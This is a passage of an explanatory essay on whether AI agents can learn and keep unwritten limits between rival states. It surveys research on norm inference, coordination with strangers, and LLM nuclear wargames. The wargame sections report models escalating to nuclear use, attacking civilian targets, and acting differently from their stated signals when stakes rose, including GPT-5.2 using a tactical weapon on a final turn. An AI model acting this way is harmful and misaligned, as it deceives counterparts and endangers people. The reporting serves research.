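NormGym included its own test of irrelevant habits, and the result looks much more favourable. The test used eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved perfectly, but gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of them and never named the habit as the norm.

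Several differences explain most of the contrast. NormGym tested a strong model on cases where it had already succeeded, while the debate study tested smaller models on norms that many of them had not mastered. A red cross also appears immediately after a particular move, so it is fairly clear what the penalty was for, whereas "no response" could refer to any feature of a message. Joint success in NormGym doesn't fall when a model picks up a harmless habit, but the debate study counted every instance of copying. The module had also been told to do some of that copying, since the Direct Edit prompt calls for a message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts. That instruction doesn't explain why Contrastive, which looks for the rule behind the refusals, also copied habits.

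NormGym's other data fit the debate study better. The researchers split the models' final guesses into separate rules. For Claude Opus 5, 43 per cent of these rules were spurious, meaning that the norm neither contained nor implied them. In one case it correctly described the required queue but also invented an exit route and several forbidden areas. Claude Opus 5 was still the best performer in NormGym, and the limits it invented often did not lower its score.

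### What restraint can prove

Rival states mostly see each other comply, which is the kind of evidence that the models in NormGym used least. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, shows how much such evidence is worth. It starts with the odds that a rule exists and multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence is with a rule than without one:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if there is a rule) / P(evidence if there is no rule)

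The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rival would strike a power station in any given month with probability 0.10 if there were no rule against it and 0.01 if there were. A quiet month then has probability 0.90 without a rule and 0.99 with one, so it multiplies the odds of a rule by 1.1. Twelve quiet months multiply them by 1.1¹², or about 3.1. Now suppose the observer's own side hits one of the rival's power stations by mistake, and the rival protests. If it would protest with probability 0.8 under a rule and 0.2 otherwise, the protest multiplies the odds by 4.

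| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a rule exists |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% |
| Twelve quiet months | 3.1 | 44% |
| Then a breach, followed by a protest | 4 | 76% |
| Or a breach, followed by no protest | 0.25 | 16% |

One breach with a clear response is therefore slightly stronger evidence of a rule than a year of restraint. The models in NormGym were right to give penalties more weight than any single act of compliance, but wrong to give compliance almost no weight, because the evidence from many such acts adds up.

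The calculation also depends on a guess about how often the rival would strike without a rule. If it had little interest in power stations and would strike with probability 0.02 a month, twelve quiet months would multiply the odds that a rule exists by only 1.13. The months may not be independent either. A rival busy with a crisis elsewhere could stay quiet all year, and counting each month separately would then exaggerate the evidence for a rule.

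The absence of attacks also can't show how broad a rule is. A month without attacks on power stations is equally likely whether the rule protects only power stations or all civilian infrastructure, so even ten such years wouldn't change the odds between the two rules. An absence of attacks on water companies would help only if the rival would otherwise have had a reason to attack them. To learn where the rule stops, an observer needs a case near its limit, but states try hardest to avoid such cases.

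Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an agent that learns in roughly this way. It watched three experienced agents gather apples beside a river while following five rules, one of which required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted. The agents did not punish one another. The learner considered 68 possible rules. It assumed that the others shared some rules and otherwise pursued their own interests, so it treated an agent's passing up an easy gain as evidence of a rule. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real.

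The learner inferred some false rules because certain situations never arose. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the learner concluded that doing so was forbidden. It also doubted that farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners, which they did, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. It made these errors even though it could see every action and had a reasonably accurate model of how the others behaved, advantages that rival governments lack.

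*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes the same distinction with an example from animal research. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at one water source, they share a habit but not a norm, because the landscape keeps them there and no animal enforces it. The paper proposes taking away a group's means of rewarding and punishing its members to see whether the habit disappears. It also proposes running the group many times from similar starting points to see whether it ever settles on a different habit. Researchers can run both tests on software agents, but they can't suspend retaliation between the United States and China for a year or rerun the Cold War, so they have to rely on accidents of history to learn the same things about states.

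An agent must also notice a silence before it can learn from it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time often failed to detect what was missing from a document, though they did extremely well at finding what was there. One suggested explanation is that a model can attend to words on a page but not to a gap where words are missing. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) sets models the harder problem of deciding whether an absence justifies a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. An agent would face that problem whenever it found no record of a protest.

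### From the café to rival states

Nobody ran these experiments to learn about states, so applying their results to states is an inference. Most of the differences make a rule harder to infer between states. A newcomer in NormGym can watch on the order of a thousand moves under one fixed norm, while the public record held only about a dozen spy exchanges before the attack on Skripal. Every breach in the café draws an immediate public penalty for that breach alone, but penalties between states are rare. Some come years late, like the British sanctions on the whole GRU, and others cover several complaints at once, like the American response to SolarWinds.

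Secrecy weakens the evidence further, since governments may, as Carson argues, hide a breach to protect the rule. In the illustration above, a breach with no protest cut the odds that a rule exists to a quarter of what they had been. If only one protest in four became public, a visible protest would still multiply the odds by 4, but silence would lower them only slightly, multiplying them by 0.84, because most protests would be invisible. An agent that read silence as permission would then be relying on very weak evidence.

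Governments can also feign outrage. If a government would protest with probability 0.6 even without a rule, because its voters expect it to, a protest multiplies the odds that a rule exists by only 1.33. A model that learns from news reports would have to distinguish sincere complaints from routine ones, which can be hard, as the Chinese statements on American espionage quoted earlier show.

The models' reliance on their own mistakes is probably the most worrying difference. In the café, a breach loses the agent 20 points and the norm stays the same. A state that tests a limit by blacking out a city may kill people and start a conflict before it learns anything, and it may destroy the rule it was trying to discover. An agent that has to learn mainly from its own violations is therefore poorly suited to learning the limits that matter most. It could more safely learn small ones this way, such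 as how many diplomats a rival will expel in reply.

### What models may know from reading

The experiments may also be unfair to the models, because real limits between states are seldom as arbitrary as a rule about saying "drendal". A ban on gas or nuclear weapons stands out for understandable reasons. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about real limits, probably including memoirs, declassified files and official statements from several countries. In Bayesian terms, this training gives a model a better starting estimate and a shorter list of plausible rules. NormGym deliberately removes that advantage, so its scores probably understate how well a model would handle a famous limit.

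The results on everyday norms partly support this reply, because they show that a model can absorb unwritten standards from text without anyone teaching it the rules. But millions of people write about behaviour on buses and at job interviews, and most of them have some experience of it. Far fewer people know how two intelligence services treat each other, and some of them have reasons to mislead. Strimling and colleagues could also define the right answer as the average of many ratings, but for a rule between two governments that average may match nobody's view, as when Washington distinguished commercial from national-security spying and Beijing did not.

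Reading more also doesn't help a model when its sources are wrong in the same direction, as newspapers were about the air war over Korea. Files opened since then have corrected some of these errors, so models probably understand the Cold War better than most people did at the time. But most files on the rules now in force in cyberspace are still closed.

Written history also goes out of date. In 2016 an agent could have read many reports of the Chinese pledge against commercial theft, and until March 2018 it could have read that exchanged spies were safe. It would have needed to notice the first signs of change and give them more weight than the many older texts. There is reason to doubt that a model would do this reliably, given the run in which GPT-5.6 Sol held on to a mistaken idea through 173 contrary moves. That idea, however, was the model's own guess rather than something it had read.

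Reading is therefore most likely to help with broad, old and well-documented limits, such as the restraint over nuclear weapons, and least likely to help with the exact scope of a recent limit. Researchers could test this by asking models how a government reacted in private to an incident whose files became public only after the models' training ended. Famous cases such as the U-2 would not work, because a model could reproduce the outcome from its training data.

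## Can AI agents settle on conventions with partners unlike themselves?

In NormGym, the norm didn't depend on the newcomer's beliefs, so the newcomer only had to discover it. Two parties forming a convention may have no existing norm to discover, so each has to guess what the other will find natural. Even an agent that is very good at a task can fail to form a convention if it learned its habits with a different partner.

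### How two competent agents fail

Suppose that agents from two rival states, A and B, keep running into each other inside third countries' networks. If both stay, they will probably expose each other, and if both leave, neither learns anything. They do best when exactly one leaves, just as exactly one of Lewis's callers has to ring back. Each state trained its agents against copies of themselves. A's agents settled on the rule that the later arrival leaves, while B's settled on the rule that the earlier arrival leaves, having had time to collect something.

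| Earlier arrival | Later arrival | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | A leaves | Success |
| B leaves | B stays | Success |
| A stays | B stays | Both risk exposure |
| B leaves | A leaves | Neither learns anything |

Each state's agents succeed every time they deal with one another but never with the other state's agents. Two agents that chose by coin toss would have succeeded half the time. Neither rule is a mistake, and no test within a single state would have revealed the problem.

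### Training for strangers

Developers often train agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The method produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where the aim is to beat the other player. In cooperative games, it tends to produce private codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this problem in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own and give each other brief hints about colour or number. A perfect score is 25. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents trained separately by the same method. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

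Their remedy, other-play, is easiest to see in a smaller game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine because it pays more, but strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average. Strangers do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

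Other-play forces an agent to find such options by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of the game during training. In Hanabi these parts are the colours, and relabelling them means a code like "blue means discard" stops working, so the agent drops it. When separately trained agents played together, their scores rose from 2.52 to 15.32 with other-play, and to 22.07 when the researchers added a second training aid. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

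The designer has to tell the method which parts of a problem are interchangeable. In Hanabi, swapping red cards for blue ones changes nothing, so the colors are interchangeable. Nobody could write such a list for espionage, and two governments might disagree about whether a telephone company and a ministry are interchangeable.

An agent can learn its future partners' convention more easily if it can watch them first. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained simulated drivers in groups of ten. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and a driver moved to a group of the other kind did badly. The researchers then gave a learner 20 recorded actions from the group it would join, two from each driver. This was far too little to teach it to drive by imitation, but enough to steer its training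 to the correct side of the road, because the recordings only had to select between two conventions that self-play would find anyway. A few incidents might likewise be enough for rival states to settle on a limit, if both knew the short list of possible limits.

By late 2026, general-purpose models had overcome much of the difficulty of playing games with strangers. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers. The agents could test their programs only with others they had written themselves. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, older self-play agents had averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with strangers. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 134 with both. Programs by different companies' models also worked together,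 and the best mixed pairs combined programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Programs by weaker models did worse.

These results depend on what the researchers asked the models to do. When told to score as highly as possible with their own copies, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. Greater ability therefore helps an agent coordinate with outsiders or develop private conventions, depending on its instructions. A state that rewards its agents only for working well with one another should expect them to develop private conventions.

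### What stands out to a model

Two agents with no shared history have to rely on focal points, which depend on what each side notices. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that economists had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list, and in the version closest to Schelling's questionnaires, players earned points only if they chose the same item as an unseen partner. Random choice would score about 1, and on a list of five items, a score of 5 means that everybody agreed.

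The models did well overall. On the Amsterdam questions, Meta's Llama models averaged 2.24 when they had to coordinate, while people averaged 1.85. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than the main group of seven models from three developers, though models from the same family matched one another more often.

The models did worst when the natural answer depended on culture. Given five times of the week to choose from, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When told that they and their partner were in Nottingham, the models nearly always chose Saturday night too. Relying on culture in this way works only if an agent knows whose culture to consult.

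Another list contained Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who had to coordinate chose Florida. Models told to pick the odd one out chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. People scored 2.88 and the models 2.86, but the score measures agreement only within each group. A person paired with one of these models would usually have failed to match its choice.

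Two agents can each be consistent and still fail to coordinate, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose there are two options, and one agent chooses X nine times in ten while its partner chooses Y nine times in ten. They match 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the partner becomes more consistent and chooses Y 95 per cent of the time, the match rate falls to 14 per cent. If the partner instead learns which option the first agent tends to choose, and chooses X nine times in ten, the rate rises to 82 per cent.

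More reasoning didn't clearly help the models either. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often reasoned at greater length and then chose the first item on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Longer reasoning may not help because an agent can't work out what a stranger finds natural without knowing something about the stranger.

Aharon and colleagues also used a game with a conflict of interest, closer to the position of rival states. Two players silently divide discs on a board, and both lose a fifth of a disc's value if they disagree about who gets it. Playing against recorded choices by university students, GPT-oss-120B had few disputes and did about as well as a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. The players seem to have used nearness to settle who got each disc, much as Schelling's commanders used the river.

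### Mixed pairs of people and machines

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated contact closes the gap between unlike partners. One partner described a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other had to pick it out of ten. The partners swapped roles each turn and saw whether they had succeeded. Every figure came up five times.

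| Pair | Correct in the first ten turns | Correct in the last ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

Pairs of people soon cut their descriptions from about 20 words to six, using comparisons such as "the ice skater". Pairs of GPT-5 copies kept describing the geometry in more than 50 words, but they reused each other's wording and understood it almost perfectly. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

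The researchers then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59 per cent of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. Copies of GPT-5 given the same instructions understood each other very well, so brevity was not the obstacle. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models interpret the figures differently.

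The tests used GPT-5 from late 2025 on a low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results give some reason for hope. They paired programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 with the bot without a description of those conventions and 20.25 with one, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with itself. But somebody had written those conventions down, which nobody has done for most limits between rivals.

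Human players also infer a lot from what a partner chooses to say. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often Hanabi players would fail if they used only the visible cards and the literal content of hints. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, while simulated pairs of simple rule-based programs failed 0.6 points more often. The programs mostly played cards that were certain to be safe, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

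The more useful games paired people with machines. People failed on 34.4 per cent of their plays when their partner was a program that chose hints without reasoning about intent. With the best of the programs that did reason about intent, they failed on 14.4 per cent, although the risk judged from the literal content of the hints was similar. People can therefore find meaning in a machine's choices if its designers put it there. Tacit bargaining depends on such meaning, because a state that maps a rival's power grid and leaves it running has made no literal statement.

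### Copies and crowds

A model should find a copy of itself the easiest partner to predict. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication, telling each that its counterpart was the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matched the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players behave alike, where a Nash equilibrium is an outcome that no player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game.

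Copies had more trouble when they needed to do different things. In games that rewarded only choosing different actions, several open models scored below −0.5 because both copies reasoned to the same choice. Two copies that met in a foreign network would face this problem if neither knew who had arrived first. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in these games. In games between teams of two or three agents with three possible actions, nearly all the models scored at or below the baseline, but the researchers left out the commercial models because of cost.

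Larger groups can form conventions without anyone in charge. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose a name from a list, gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 otherwise, and remembered only its last five meetings. The populations reliably settled on one name, but they sometimes favored a particular one. When the options were X and Y, all 40 runs settled on X, whereas only 24 of 40 settled on F when the options were F and J.

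A larger population can strengthen this bias. Anagnou and Salge describe a follow-up by Flint and colleagues in which the same word won every time once the population passed a certain size. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Two states with thousands of agents each might therefore develop conventions that are very stable among their own agents but differ between the states because their models differ.

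Whether agents settle on a shared convention also depends on who deals with whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, linked 16 agents so that each dealt with only three neighbours, and ran the naming game 432 times. When the links formed clusters, more competing conventions survived. Agents with longer memories settled faster, but into groups that kept different conventions. Agents that connected clusters matched their partners less often than the rest. Contact between states is probably clustered too, since allies share tools and intelligence that they keep from rivals. If agents behave similarly there, each bloc could develop its own idea of acceptable conduct, and the agents that deal with the other side would fail to coordinate most often.

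Seeing the other side's convention may not be enough to fix this. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports that an agent may observe another model family's convention without adopting and keeping it. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed-model teams scored lower on coordination than the same models did in uniform teams, although the mixed teams mostly did better on the basic tasks. Chirra and colleagues' mixed pairs were more successful, perhaps because those agents were told to prepare for unfamiliar partners and had time to do so.

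### Restraint between pricing algorithms

Most of these games reward players for matching, so they don't show whether agents would show restraint when they could gain by abandoning it. Pricing algorithms provide better evidence. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge summarise, algorithms that learn by trial and error repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Prices varied across 1,000 runs under identical conditions, so the limit the algorithms settled on could have been different, and they maintained it by threatening retaliation.

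Anagnou and Salge contrast this with high-speed trading, where firms spent heavily to react a few milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated cable cut the round trip for messages between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No firm could punish another for being fast, so none held back. Pre-positioning in civilian networks may resemble this race more than it resembles pricing if victims cannot punish the intruder.

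Restraint is much easier to learn in markets than in espionage. Prices are public, so a firm can see a rival's cut at once and know who made it. In the earlier worked example's terms, every breach is detected and there are almost no false alarms. The firm can respond with a price cut of about the right size, then raise its price again later. An intelligence service may discover an intrusion months late and blame the wrong state, and it has no common unit for comparing a stolen archive with an expelled diplomat. The pricing algorithms could also experiment over very many rounds without real losses. They also learned alongside each other, and the Hanabi results show that success between agents that trained together is poor evidence that either could cooperate with a stranger.

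### Who supplies the stakes?

Anagnou and Salge object that in most of this research the experimenters give the agents their reasons to care. The naming game's instructions told each agent to maximise its points and promised points for matching. Theory predicts that conventions will form under those conditions, so the experiment shows that models can sustain a convention when they have a stake in it, but not what they would treat as at stake without those instructions. Their example is a purchasing agent that has orders to get a good deal but is also inclined to help the supplier. Nobody has assigned points to either aim, and the agent's training will affect how it balances them.

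The objection is serious for espionage. An agent with orders to copy a ministry's letters gains nothing by meeting a rival's expectations, and it may never look for a convention it could easily have learned. Laboratory experiments with people also set payoffs, as Anagnou and Salge acknowledge, but researchers already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory.

Payoffs do not explain everything, however. In another experiment, agents repeatedly decided how much to donate to one another, and the more successful ones passed advice to the next generation. Under the same rules, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running GPT-4o. When the researchers let agents give up resources to punish one another, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources. All three models are old, but the differences suggest that the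 choice of model can affect whether agents remain restrained. Governments also have reason to test how harshly their agents retaliate before deploying them.

### Two states and their models

Applying these laboratory results to rival governments is again an inference. They suggest that if two states use different models, each side's agents will coordinate well among themselves and less reliably with the other side's. Chirra and colleagues' agents largely avoided this problem, but they had the same rules, a shared goal and instructions to be compatible with strangers. Each rival state would have to arrange at least some of these conditions on its own, and might suspect that the other had not.

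A state could narrow the gap by studying the other side's model. Several of the strongest Chinese models are public, so an American agency can run them thousands of times and record which limits they tend to choose. Chinese agencies can do much the same with American models through ordinary accounts. In the calculation above, such knowledge raised the match rate from 18 to 82 per cent. It would be less reliable if the rival had secretly retrained its model or given it unusual instructions.

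Rivals may also use nearly the same model. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude, an American product. Two copies of a model would probably settle on the same limits more easily, but their agreement would not bind the governments behind them. Both copies might treat dormant code in a power grid as ordinary espionage, while each government would be furious to find the other's code in its own grid. Neither copy would be likely to notice the error, because the other's behaviour would keep confirming it.

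When rival states use the same model, each can also exploit the other's restraint more easily. A state that can run its rival's agent in private can learn what reassures the agent, but it can also search for the largest intrusion the agent will let pass.

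## Do AI agents hold back when a limit stands in their way?

Two agents that have settled on the same limit may still drop it the first time they would gain by breaking it. Most of the evidence on whether agents keep to a limit when it puts them at a disadvantage comes from simulated crises in which models play national leaders.

Researchers have tested the unwritten limit on using nuclear weapons more than any other. No state has used one in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence alone does not explain this, and that a norm against nuclear use also restrained leaders. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so the limit between those states remains largely unwritten. It makes a good test because it is broad, old and so famous that a model that breaks it was almost certainly trained on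 text about it.

Early results were worrying. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Models of that period also broke written rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, and accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on.

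### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed test so far is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, signalled what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps, from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the steps. Both sides acted at the same time. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and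 a large enough lead ended the game. Actions at the nuclear level also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moved the action further up the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use or higher | Games reaching a threat to destroy cities or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Actions that matched signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
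| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |

The first column overstates how often the models fired a weapon. Payne placed threats to destroy cities above tactical strikes on the ladder, so the column also counts models that only made such a threat. The figures for all-out war likewise overstate how often the models chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step and an accident escalated the move to all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, which it did once, on the fourth turn of a game.

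Claude's signals became less reliable as the stakes rose. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time on the lower steps of the escalation ladder. In the middle of the ladder, where nuclear use begins, it did more than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. A rival that had learned to trust Claude when the stakes were low would have badly misjudged it when they were high. Payne considers this pattern a deliberate strategy. However, each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so a signal could build or damage a reputation but couldn't warn a rival about that turn's action.

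Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

### The last turn

In nine of the games, Payne set no deadline beyond a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight of its games and won six. In one of those wins, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and used a tactical nuclear weapon to win.

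GPT-5.2's reasoning follows the first worked example, in which only later losses deter a breach. No losses can follow the last turn, so nothing deters a breach then. Both sides can foresee this, which gives each a reason to break the rule a turn earlier. Relations between real states have no last turn, but a government creates one for its agent when it sets a deadline for an operation.

Deadlines made little difference to the other two models. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198 on Payne's scale and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. But Claude may also have responded to the end of a game. Only two of the games without deadlines lasted the full 40 turns, and in one of them Claude was losing to GPT-5.2 at the last turn. Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy GPT-5.2's cities, and it won.

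Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, he told the models that whichever side struck first would probably survive, while the other faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime. A cleaner test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

### A game that rewards winning

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that chose the higher step of escalation gained territory, so even a token concession tended to lose some. A threat to destroy cities counted as a lesser threat until one side had broken the nuclear taboo by using a tactical weapon. Payne also warned leaders in their briefings that allies would desert them if they backed down. In one briefing, Payne mentioned the nuclear taboo by name and wrote that it existed for good reason, but that "all options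 must be considered".

The scoring also removed much of what makes nuclear use unattractive to a real government. Suppose that a state is certain to lose unless it uses a nuclear weapon. Using one brings victory, worth V, with probability s, and national destruction with probability c. If destruction is worse than an ordinary defeat by an amount L, using the weapon pays when

sV > cL.

In Payne's win-loss record, a destroyed country and one slightly behind on territory both count as losses. Destruction carries no extra penalty, so any chance of victory justifies using the weapon. If the weapon had a 50% chance of bringing victory and a 10% chance of bringing destruction, a real government should hold back once destruction is more than five times as bad as victory is good.

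The two sides gained nothing from mutual restraint, so they had little reason to form an unwritten rule. The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would behave when both sides could benefit from a compromise.

The design can't explain everything, though, because models facing the same rules behaved differently. In the scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing ground. Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns there. Claude could also be patient. When Payne's briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini then de-escalated, and Claude gradually built up an advantage and won.

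GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines, but that was not enough to sustain an unwritten rule either. Such a rule needs each side to hold back and to respond when the other doesn't, and without a deadline GPT-5.2 mostly did only the first. It issued 241 conditional threats over the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, but often failed to act on them, and its rivals came to ignore them.

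Claude did have a firm limit, since in 14 games it repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never chose to do so. Payne concludes that the models drew their main line at total war, whereas states have drawn it at the first use of any nuclear weapon. Schelling's reasoning about gas explains why the states' line is easier for rivals to share. "No nuclear weapons" differs in kind from the alternatives, while a limit somewhere above first use leaves open how many weapons are allowed and against what targets. An agent that reliably stops at its own line gives a rival little reassurance if the rival would already have retaliated for an earlier step.

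Payne had no human players to compare with the models. He also points out that history may exaggerate the strength of the nuclear taboo, because every great-power crisis since 1945 ended without nuclear use, and nobody knows how leaders would act under greater pressure. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran another wargame with AI players, about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. They say nobody yet knows what causes the escalation, and they call for research into it. One possible cause, according to Matlin (2026) in *Position*, is that a language model also acts as umpire in some wargames, and its account of what happened can escalate the crisis. Payne avoided this problem by using fixed rules, but those rules also affected the result.

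### Questions without a prize

The clearest check on Payne's findings comes from a test with no winner. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding extra sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers.

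In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and the Chinese model GLM did so most often, in 23 per cent. Nearly all the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

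Part of the gap between this result and Payne's is arithmetic. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model had many opportunities to use a weapon in each one. If a model used a nuclear weapon with a probability of 0.02 on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in 28 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). To reach GPT-5.2's 64 per cent, it would need a probability of about 0.06 per turn, and to reach Claude's 86 per cent, about 0.12. These figures are rough, since turns in a crisis are not independent and Payne's count includes threats. They suggest that the game made nuclear use several times more likely than single questions did, which is a large difference but much smaller than the one between 86 and 2 per cent.

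Unlike in the game, a model in the benchmark answers once, with no opponent and no consequences to deal with afterwards. The test can therefore show what a model recommends, but not whether it would follow that recommendation under pressure. Models also could not negotiate privately or ask for more information.

A third study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), falls between the two. It gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and choices that groups of students had received in courses at American universities. The scenarios covered crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, that fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, and every model chose more severe actions. The students' choices also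 became more severe, so the scenarios probably account for some of the change. The models still explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, so their stated reasons would have been a poor guide to where they would stop.

### What inconsistency does to a rule

Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. Some variation was inevitable because the researchers used a setting that adds some chance to each answer. They also shuffled the options every time, but the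 order had only a small effect on escalation answers.

An agent that is inconsistent about an unwritten rule weakens the rule, because rivals learn the rule from what the agent does. In the earlier illustration, a state with a rule against striking power stations still struck them in one month out of a hundred, and twelve months without a strike multiplied the odds that the rule existed by 3.1. If that state relies on an inconsistent agent, which strikes in five months out of a hundred, twelve quiet months multiply the odds by only 1.9. The chance of a quiet year also falls from 89 to 54 per cent.

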